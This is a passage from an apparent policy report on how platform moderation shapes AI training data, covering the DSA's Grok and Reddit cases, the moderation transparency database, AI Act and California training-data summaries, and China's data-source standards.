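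It is also uncertain when OpenAI must carry out an extra assessment, which is required before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May point out that AI services change much faster than traditional ones and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. A new model trained on a different corpus might look the same to users but answer medical questions quite differently. If OpenAI treated it as a routine update, nobody would have to examine the change before release.

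The designation also covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI supplies models to other companies, and a pharmacy's chatbot that uses one could give the same false answer without being part of a very large service.

Even so, the Commission now supervises Reddit and services from two companies that buy its posts, OpenAI and Google, whose search engine is also in the top tier. It could ask Reddit how many posts about a drug its moderators removed, and ask OpenAI how ChatGPT answers questions about that drug. Neither company can see both sets of records. The Commission would still need to explain why the information was relevant to a systemic risk, which depends on the unsettled question about Article 34.

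### Grok and X

The objection that the harm arises in another company's product is weaker when the platform and the developer have the same owner. Since 2024, the social network X has offered the Grok chatbot, which generates text and images and gives context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Grok's developer, xAI, bought X in March 2025. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, said they would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

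In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress and sexualise photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, and whether it submitted the special assessment that the act requires before such a launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

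At the same time, the Commission extended a case opened in 2023 to cover X's recommender system. PPC Land reports that this includes the effects of switching to a system based on Grok. The same family of AI products may therefore both answer X users' questions and help decide which posts they see.

The Grok investigation is still open. The Commission's record of its actions against X, updated on 6 November, lists no preliminary findings for that investigation, and on 3 December Vergnolle described its outcome as still to come.

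Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, even though X, like every other very large service, has to undergo a yearly audit. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If a company can leave out a chatbot that appears on its own site, it could leave out the effects of its moderation on training data even more easily.

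Whether X was entitled to leave Grok out of its risk assessment depends on what counts as a "related system", a term the DSA doesn't define. Yaşar argues that Grok probably qualifies, because people can use it inside X and post its pictures there directly, and X and xAI have merged their operations. X's assessment would then have to cover how the chatbot and its model work, and what happens to the pictures after someone posts them. Vergnolle, who examined how the companies and their products fit together, concludes that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system.

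Yaşar also argues that text or pictures generated by a platform's own software fit awkwardly into the DSA, which was written with other people's content in mind. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by treating Grok as a feature of X, like a recommender system.

The investigation concerns Grok's outputs, not its training data. But if Grok is a related system, then X's use of its posts to train Grok is a data practice connected to that system, and Recital 84 says companies should consider such practices. X couldn't avoid doing so by saying that another company was responsible. It would have to assess how leaving up abuse or propaganda affects Grok's answers, and whether its removals leave important information out of Grok's training data.

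The same argument would not work for Reddit and OpenAI. ChatGPT isn't built into Reddit, and a contract to supply text hardly makes ChatGPT one of Reddit's systems. If the Commission relied on this argument alone, a platform that trained its own chatbot would have to assess the effects of its moderation, while one that sold the same posts to an outside developer would not. That would be odd, because the posts could affect both models in the same way.

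### Where the AI Act comes in

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but more narrowly, to mean a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models and has large effects on the EU's market or on society. The model's developer must assess this risk, whether or not the model is part of a popular service.

Some models fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a company builds a model into a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk rules apply and regulators should presume that the developer has met the matching duties in the AI Act. The presumption fails if "significant systemic risks" that the DSA doesn't cover appear in the model. Yaşar reads this as an attempt to avoid enforcing two laws against the same problem, but notes that it remains unclear how the laws will work together.

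This arrangement could leave some risks unassessed. X might argue that the AI Act already deals with Grok's training and leave it out of its DSA assessment. xAI might then rely on Recital 118 and argue that the DSA assessment covers the model. The recital's exception is supposed to prevent this, but someone first has to identify the risk that both assessments missed. Recitals only help to interpret a law, so Recital 118 can't by itself release a developer from duties in the AI Act's articles.

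The DSA is a better fit than the AI Act for the problem of missing posts about an antidepressant. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules concern risks specific to advanced capabilities, and a chatbot's failure to mention a side effect is hard to describe as one. Under the DSA, it is enough that the service could foreseeably harm public health. OpenAI would therefore have reason to consider the problem in ChatGPT, but perhaps neither law's systemic-risk rules would require anyone to look for it in a pharmacy's chatbot running on the same model.

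## What moderation transparency reports show

The Commission would need a record of Reddit's removals before it could compare them with ChatGPT's answers. The DSA makes platforms produce several records: a notice to each affected user, a copy of that notice in a public database, and regular reports with totals. Approved researchers can also ask the largest platforms for more data. These duties are meant to let people check how platforms treat users, but they are much less useful for studying training data because the public records don't identify the posts.

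### From a private notice to a public database

Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or the service's terms must send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of software. It must also name the law or rule, explain why the post falls under it, and tell the author how to appeal. The duty doesn't cover posts that users delete themselves or deceptive bulk advertising, so services remove a good deal of spam without sending a statement.

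Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send each statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Small companies are exempt. In September 2026 the Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

The public files don't go back far enough to cover many corpora. The Olmo 3 team used crawls from long before September 2023, and the database has nothing from that period. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the daily files move to internal storage after 18 months, although its *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for downloads. If the shorter period applies, no statements from 2024 remain on the public site.

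### What an entry contains

Platforms fill in a form with 35 fields, some of them optional, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists in full.

| What a researcher might ask | What the entry offers |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | The platform's name, and whether software found the post or made the decision |
| What did the platform do? | Removal, demotion, age restriction, label, account suspension and so on |
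| Why? | A category from a fixed list, the law or rule, and free-text explanations |
| When? | The dates of the post and the decision, without times, and sometimes an end date |
| Where does the restriction apply? | A list of European countries |
| What kind of content was it? | Text, image, video and so on; the language is optional |
| Which post was it? | Nothing |
| Did the author appeal, and who won? | Nothing |

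The "content identifier" field accepts only a product's barcode number. Another field holds a unique code that identifies the statement rather than the post. The Commission leaves out the moderated content. It also leaves out the options for appeal, because they matter only to the person who received the statement.

The list of countries also doesn't show whether a platform removed a post worldwide. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million statements and found that 99% of the decisions applied throughout the EU or the wider European Economic Area. But the form accepts no countries outside that area, so if a platform hid a post only from Europeans, the entry would look the same as one for a worldwide removal. A crawler with an American internet address could still reach the hidden post.

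### Errors and empty explanations

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, used a language model to grade 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, and checked the grades himself. Eighteen statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another explained that it didn't know when the content had been posted and had copied the date of its own decision to upload the statement.

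This sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements came from one day, but the vagueness is a common complaint. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research in which most submissions mentioned a breach of the platform's terms and little else. The copied date is a bigger problem for anyone studying crawls, because it makes a post that may have been online for months seem to have disappeared the day it was posted, before a crawler was likely to find it.

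Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion moderation statements from eight social networks between March and October 2024. Four of the networks reported moderating some content before its author had posted it. TikTok sent more than 12,000 such statements on one day in May, though these were about 0.1% of its total for that day. X reported that it acted on the same day in every case and did 99% of the work by hand, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

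On average, the networks put about 41% of their recent statements into a catch-all category, "scope of platform service", only slightly less than when the database opened. The Commission has since renamed it "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and it remains the most common category. Decisions enforcing a ban on medical advice would probably be filed there. The form offers "risk for public health" as a keyword, but keywords are optional, and four of the eight networks never filled in an optional field.

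### Two sets of figures for the same decisions

Articles 15 and 42 require platforms to publish reports with totals at least once a year, and twice a year if they are very large. These reports used to differ so much in format that outsiders could hardly compare them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates. The first reports to use them were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

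*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks these reports against 630 million database entries from the same eight networks. The table's two columns, which should match, show actions that some of these networks took on their own initiative under their own terms in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
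|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X sends the database only decisions about illegal content. Almost all of X's roughly 218,000 entries concerned synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and a few dozen concerned text. The database contains practically nothing about the writing that X removes, even though X's posts help train Grok.

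The new templates also include recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a platform's software catches. In principle, anyone buying or copying posts would want this number, because it indicates how much abuse is left to filter out. Facebook reported 0.52, X 0.99 and YouTube 0.0015. The companies probably calculated different things, since YouTube's figure, taken literally, would mean that its software misses nearly everything that breaks the rules. A developer couldn't safely use any of these figures to set a filter.

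Trujillo and colleagues found that the median Pinterest item in the database had been online for 372 days when the platform acted on it. A monthly crawl could have copied it about a dozen times by then. If much of the content other platforms moderate is also old, someone has already archived a lot of what they remove.

### Who removes posts on Reddit

In a 2023 filing with the state of California, Reddit distinguishes its site-wide Content Policy from the rules that volunteers enforce in each subreddit. Software helps apply both. Reddit runs its own filters, and moderators can set up AutoModerator, a tool that removes posts matching patterns they choose.

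Reddit itself decides on copyright removals. In the first half of 2026, rightsholders reported 465,803 items and Reddit removed 258,855, or over 55%, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit’s Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. When a removal affects someone in the EU, Reddit clearly must provide a statement of reasons, because the company made the decision and based it on a law.

It is less clear whether the volunteers' removals count as moderation under the DSA, which defines moderation as something a provider does about illegal content or breaches of its own terms. The volunteers aren't the provider, and a subreddit's ban on medical advice isn't obviously one of Reddit's terms. But they use powers that Reddit granted, and the author loses the post whoever removes it.

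Reddit doesn't seem to treat every removal by a volunteer moderator as needing a statement. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* reproduces a 2026 announcement of a small test in which Reddit notifies users when a moderator removes their post without adding a reason. The notice doesn't give a reason either, and the test excludes comments and everything AutoModerator removes. Reddit would have little need for this test if it already sent these users full statements. The removals most likely to take patients' accounts off Reddit are therefore probably missing from the EU database, though Reddit may handle European users differently.

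### Reversed decisions

The European Commission counted almost 50 million moderation decisions that platforms reversed in two years. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that appeals had restored millions of removed items. The larger figure may include reversed decisions about accounts or demotions, so it isn't a count of restored posts. The number of mistakes is probably higher, because someone who wrote one post under a pseudonym may not bother to appeal.

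Suppose a platform removes a post on 3 September, a crawler copies the page on 10 September, and the author wins her appeal on 24 September. The post is back online, but it is missing from the September crawl. The platform's entry in the database still shows a removal with no end date, because the form has no field for an appeal and the Commission's instructions describe no way to amend a statement. In its next report, the platform will include the appeal in its total of successful appeals but won't link it to any entry. A researcher who relied on the database would count the post as missing from October's crawl too, though it may well be there.

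### Trying to match removals to a crawl

Suppose a large forum site bans medical advice on 1 March, and a researcher wants to know how much text the ban kept out of the April crawl. She downloads the site's statements and keeps those that record the removal of a text post after 1 March. If the site names the new rule in its explanations, she can select the statements that cite it. Suppose there are 40,000.

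She then has to find out which of the 40,000 posts were on pages that the crawler copied, but she can't, because the crawl lists its pages by web address and the statements contain no addresses. Only one field in the statements sounds as if it could link them to the crawl, and it contains barcodes.

She could try to estimate the loss instead. If the crawler copied 5% of the affected pages and the average post had 20 tokens, the crawl lost 40,000 tokens to the ban. If it copied half of them and the average post had 200 tokens, the loss was 4 million, or 100 times as much. She could not determine from the statements which estimate is closer to the true loss.

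Comparing the February and April crawls would help her only a little. If a post appears in February and a "removed" placeholder replaces it in April, she can see what was removed. But neither crawl contains posts that were written after the February visit and removed before the April one, and these probably include many of the posts she is looking for. The platform's own search tools may not help. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of that site's data service, found that the number of posts returned for a search changed with the sort order and that users could not select a date range.

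### What would have to be added

Three additions would be enough.

| Addition | What it would settle | Cost to users' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A coded form of the page's web address | Whether the crawler copied the page | High if anyone can decode it, since the page may show who wrote the post |
| Times of removal and restoration | Whether the post was on the page at that moment | Low, though exact times help to single out a post |
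| Length of the removed text | How much text the crawl lost | Low, unless an old copy of the post survives somewhere |

The address is the hardest part to publish safely, because anyone with an old crawl could use it to look up what the woman wrote about her antidepressant, along with her username and the rule she broke. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect her, because someone could hash every address in the crawl and look for matches. The platform should instead compute the hash with a secret key that it shares only with a regulator. The researcher would send the regulator the crawl's addresses and copying times, and the regulator would match them and return totals, withholding any that covered only a few people.

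Suppose the regulator finds that 12,000 of the 40,000 posts belonged to pages in the crawl. The site removed 9,000 of these before the crawler copied the pages, and had restored 500 of them by then. The crawl therefore lost 8,500 posts, or 1.02 million tokens at an average of 120 tokens each. This estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out everything that people didn't write because of the ban, but it would still be far better than a range from 40,000 to 4 million.

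Article 40 might provide the same information without any change to the database. It lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, and the Commission suggests this route for anyone who needs the content behind a statement. It has had a slow start in Germany, where applicants withdrew six of the eight requests the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. Reddit will have to accept such requests once its new duties begin. The Commission named Ireland's regulator as helping to supervise Reddit in its announcement, but named the Netherlands in its list of services. However, researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country.

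The request must be for research into systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, so a regulator would first have to decide whether Article 34 covers effects on another company's model.

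## Laws that make developers disclose their training sources

A researcher who knew exactly which posts a forum had removed would still need to know which models had trained on that forum. Most developers don't volunteer this information, but the EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 now require them to publish some of it. Both laws require only a summary, so their usefulness to the researcher depends largely on how much detail the summary must contain.

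### The duty in the AI Act

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty covers every such model on the EU market, including free, open ones. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

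Developers must fill in a standard form, which the European Commission published with an explanation in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists copyright first among the reasons for requiring disclosure and also mentions data protection. The Commission hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study a model's limitations and the risks that come with its data. A shortage of patients' accounts of a drug would be one such limitation.

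| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | The model, its release date in the EU, the languages and types of content, the latest date of data collection, and a rough size |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Private datasets from other organisations | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of content; other private datasets by name only if they are publicly known |
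| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the first and last month of collection; the kinds of website; the main domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and a description of those services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books |
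| Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The form covers all stages of training, but not text that a finished model looks up while answering. It would therefore not have to include the search snippets that Perplexity allegedly took from Google. A developer that trains a released model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

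Some of the answers can be very vague. Developers choose one of three ranges for the size of their text data: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. *Olmo 3*'s main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens falls in the same range as a corpus 5,000 times smaller.

### Which websites a developer has to name

A developer must rank the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, and list the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large and a small developer each trained on text from 2 million domains, the large one would have to list 200,000 and the small one 1,000, so neither would have to list a health forum that ranked 250,000th.

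The rule probably covers most of the text in a corpus, because a few websites tend to supply most of it, as they did for WebText. But the list is likely to leave out a small forum, even if it is the main source of public writing on a rare illness. The European Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, whether they used a site that isn't on the list. The forum's owner can therefore ask, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

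The list also identifies websites only by domain. It would show "reddit.com" without distinguishing a subreddit where patients compare side effects from one that bans the subject.

The rule applies only to pages crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, which belongs in a different part of the form. A developer that got all its web text from Common Crawl could name that one source and list no websites.

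Developers may not have to name even a famous public dataset if it is small enough. The template treats a dataset as "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that the developer used, measured after filtering. If all of Olmo 3's main corpus came from public datasets, the threshold would be 177 billion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 2.5 billion, so a developer with the same data could describe them in general terms without naming them, although the Olmo team does name them.

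### Licensed posts and the developer's own users

The template requires the least detail about text that a developer has paid for. OpenAI and Google both have licences for Reddit's posts, but neither has to mention Reddit in this part of the form. They can answer that they have a licence from a rightsholder or its representative, and that it covers text.

The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the contract and so already know about it. This makes sense for a newspaper that sells its own articles, but much less for Reddit, where users own what they write and have no part in the negotiations. A patient checking whether her posts trained a particular model would learn more from the form if the developer had crawled them than if it had bought them.

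Developers that own a platform must state whether they trained on its users' data, and describe the service. This should apply to xAI, which bought X in 2025. If xAI trained Grok on people's posts, it should identify X in its summary, but it would not have to disclose how many posts it used or which ones X had removed or made less visible.

These gaps are deliberate. The act directs the Commission to take account of trade secrets, and the template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or how they select their data. Competitors could learn a lot from those details, but so could anyone trying to work out why a model can provide so little information about a subject.

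### How auditors graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the project. They settled on six criteria after reviewing earlier research on the quality of technical documents. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine a summary's grade for transparency. Accessibility and comprehension determine its grade for usefulness, meaning how well it helps people act on their rights.

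The team turned these qualities into 242 separate checks, including 46 on crawled data and 30 on the whole document. The checks can show that a developer left a field blank or answered it vaguely, but not that the answers are true, because the auditors don't have the training data. A developer could in principle get a good grade for a summary that left out an embarrassing source.

In January 2026 an exhaustive search found only five summaries of training data. By late March four developers had published any, all of them small or working on open models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among those that had not published one. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*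 suggested that developers were waiting for someone else to publish a complete summary first, since nobody could fine them until August.

The number has grown quickly since then. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that tracks the summaries, listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. These are some of the grades, on a scale from A+ to F.

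| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

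Thirteen of the 64 summaries got at least a B+ for transparency, and none came from the large American or Chinese companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all got C+ or lower. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since a developer that works mostly with public datasets can name its sources without revealing much. But the high grades show that developers can fill in the form properly.

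The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Google made 14 of them, more than any other developer. This count is preliminary and depends partly on what qualifies as a separate model. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, Sol might not need its own summary.

### No list of websites

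On 7 August, when it knew of 39 summaries, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary, for instance, listed no domains, although Reddit is suing the company for allegedly scraping its users' posts. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers said they used Common Crawl, but not which versions.

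The finding about websites is serious because the template explicitly calls for them. But it's four months old, and the lab has since found 41 more summaries, so it may not hold for all the current ones. It also doesn't show that every developer broke the rule, since those that relied entirely on other people's datasets had no domains to list.

The lab had other complaints. Mistral and other companies didn't identify their crawlers, which makes it hard for a site to block them or find them in its logs. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of removing illegal content, so a reader can't tell what either company did. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention child sexual abuse material where it should have described how the company removed illegal content.

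The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documents describing its models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz propose in their *Recommendations* (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, host every summary in one place. That would make missing summaries easier to spot and let website owners search all the summaries at once for their site's name.

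### What enforcement has changed

The AI Office spent the first year in discussions with developers, because it had no power to penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had formal powers to investigate developers and enforce the rules, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Developers that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

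The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that these requests went to developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about security and safety.

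Some accounts date the requests to September, probably because the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes the briefing.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate models and require companies to take specific steps.

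The prospect of fines seems to have led more developers to publish summaries. The auditors knew of five summaries in January, 39 in the week after enforcement began and 80 by December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer they could find with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs. The quality of the summaries hasn't improved nearly as much. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating whether the summaries comply.

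How far the office will go is uncertain. The EU AI Act Newsletter points out that Article 91 lets it demand technical documents as well as the summaries. But the Commission has made clear that it won't check whether a developer used a particular work. If a forum's owner thinks a summary wrongly omits the forum, the office could ask the developer to correct it, but the owner would have to go to court over the use of the posts. There, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, rightsholders would have to prove that the developer used their content. Many would hope to learn that from the summary.

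The office also has a lot of other work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which will probably seem more urgent than an incomplete list of websites.

A new complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models may help. A pharmacy whose chatbot gives poor answers about antidepressants could tell the office that the model's summary doesn't show where its medical text came from. The pharmacy doesn't own any of that text, but the Commission also intends the summaries to help such businesses judge how diverse a model's data is before using the model.

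### California's shorter list

California passed Assembly Bill 2013 in 2024, and developers had to comply by 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems that people in California can use, if the developer has released or substantially changed them since the start of 2022. It reaches back further than the AI Act, which gives developers of older models until 2027 to comply. It exempts a few kinds of systems, such as those made only for national security.

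The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, including their sources or owners and the types and approximate number of data points. It must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when the data was collected, and whether the developer used AI-generated data.

| | AI Act | Assembly Bill 2013 |
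|---|---|---|
| Form | A standard template | No standard template |
| Websites | The main domains a developer crawled | Sources or owners of datasets, but no list of domains |
| Dates | First and last month of crawling | Period of collection, and when the developer first used each dataset |
| Filtering | Removal of illegal content and respect for copyright opt-outs | Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose |
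| Penalties | Fines set out in the act | None set out in the law itself |

California's requirement on data cleaning is more useful than the EU's form to anyone studying moderation. The EU's form doesn't require a developer to mention a filter that drops pages with rude words, because the filter removes mostly lawful text. Under California's law, the developer should disclose that it cleaned the data and explain why. But the law provides no template and requires only a high-level summary, so a sentence about improving quality could be enough.

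xAI sued California's attorney general in federal court in December 2025 to have the law struck down. The company argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, in breach of the American constitution. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case was under way. His ruling was preliminary and didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

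The trade secret argument is weaker against a law that accepts general descriptions of training data than against one that demands a detailed account, and xAI has since published general summaries for the EU, including one for Grok 4.5. If courts accepted the argument even for general descriptions, an American state would find it very hard to require the information that would link a model to a forum's decisions.

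### What a perfect summary would leave out

Suppose a developer with its own crawler completes every field of the EU template truthfully. The crawler ran from January 2024 to June 2026, and one of the sites it copied was a large health forum. In March 2025, the forum banned medical advice and then deleted old threads that broke the new rule.

The summary would give the forum's domain but not the date it was copied, because the template requires only the dates of the whole crawl. If the crawler copied the forum in February 2025, the corpus could contain thousands of patients' accounts of side effects, but if it first came in June 2026, it would have found hardly any. The developer would write the same summary in both cases.

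The summary also wouldn't include the forum's rules or the number of posts its moderators had removed. The developer probably doesn't know these details, and the AI Act doesn't require a platform to tell the developer. The summary also wouldn't show whether a quality filter had discarded the remaining posts, or whether the developer had used some of them several times in training.

Common Crawl lets developers avoid listing websites, but it could provide better evidence about dates. Each of its crawls, or snapshots, covers a short period, and anyone can look up which pages it contains. If a developer named the snapshots it used, a researcher could open the copies of the forum's pages and see whether the patients' posts were still there. She still couldn't tell which pages had passed the developer's filters, but she would know much more about the forum than she would from a list of domains.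 The template asks for the name of each large dataset and gives snapshots of Common Crawl as an example, so the AI Office could reasonably insist that developers identify the snapshots.

The Commission could add a field to the template for the months in which a developer's own crawler visited each listed domain. Those dates would tell a competitor little about how the developer selects or weights its text. The Commission has said it will revise the template if experience shows a need. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and testing the fields with their intended users, but none of their six proposals for the template includes dates for each domain.

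Filters are harder to disclose because a developer's method of selecting text is often valuable to it. The developer could publicly describe its filters in general terms, including any lists of banned words, and give the exact settings to the AI Office in confidence. The office could then run the filters on a sample of a forum's posts and report what share they discard.

With these changes, a researcher could compare the date of the copy with the date of the forum's ban, if the forum had kept a dated record of its rules. She would still have to ask the forum how many posts the ban had removed by the time the copy was made.

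## China's rule that developers test each data source

China holds developers responsible for what each data source contains. Before collecting text from a site, a developer must test a sample of it, and if more than 5% is illegal or harmful, it may not use the site. The government's list of harmful content includes political speech. By contrast, the disclosure laws in Europe and California don't stop a developer from training on a badly moderated website.

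### Which rules are in force

Article 7 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take effective steps to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a university that trains a model only for its own research is exempt.

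Article 7 contains no numbers. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, supplied them in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The current text is its successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it jointly with the national standards body, and an English translation is available as SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The new standard covers the same subjects as the 2024 document, which TC260 doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn.

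SAMR classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but developers would find it hard to ignore in practice. Article 17 of the interim measures requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, and one of the standard's stated purposes is to support that filing. A developer that skipped the source tests would probably have to convince officials in some other way that its data was acceptable.

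The 5% limit is the same in both versions, but the 2025 text drops two notable requirements. The older document barred developers from using any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The most natural reading of that ban would have excluded Chinese-language Wikipedia. Under the 2025 text, a blocked site could in principle qualify by passing the test, unless another law prevents it. The older document also required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign the company's self-assessment.

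### From the first sample to the finished corpus

A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The developer checks a random sample from each source, either by hand, with a keyword list or with a classifier.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Test a random sample from the source | At most 5% illegal or harmful |
| After collection | Test a sample of what it collected | At most 5% illegal or harmful |
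| Before training | Filter all the data | None |
| Finished corpus, checked by hand | Test at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Finished corpus, checked by software | Test at least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The second test can catch a site that has changed since the first, or a source that passed the first by chance. The corpus checks come from an appendix of suggested methods. A corpus can pass a hand check of 4,000 items with up to 160 failures. The appendix also recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

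Developers must also keep records of where their data came from. For text that a developer collected itself, the suggested inspection checks at least 1,000 items for a source and a timestamp. The inspector then checks whether any of 100 of them came from pages whose owners had refused collection, for example through robots.txt. The standard requires developers to obey robots.txt files, although the protocol itself does not. If a developer buys data, the seller must vouch for its source, quality and safety, and provide evidence.

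A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025 (SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025)), requires developers to attach a web address to every sample taken from a website. An investigator with an address and a timestamp could work out whether a developer copied a forum before or after the forum banned medical advice. The EU's public summaries don't show this. The Chinese records aren't public, but Article 19 of the interim measures requires providers to explain their data sources to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential.

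The companion standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. SAMR probably uses "source" to mean a broad category, such as websites, other organisations or the service's own users, because the standard's checklist refers to each "kind" of source. If each website counted as a separate source, a developer could use no more than 100 websites per language.

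### What counts as illegal or harmful

The main standard lists 31 risks, and 29 of them count towards the 5% limit:

- eight breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
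- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's health.

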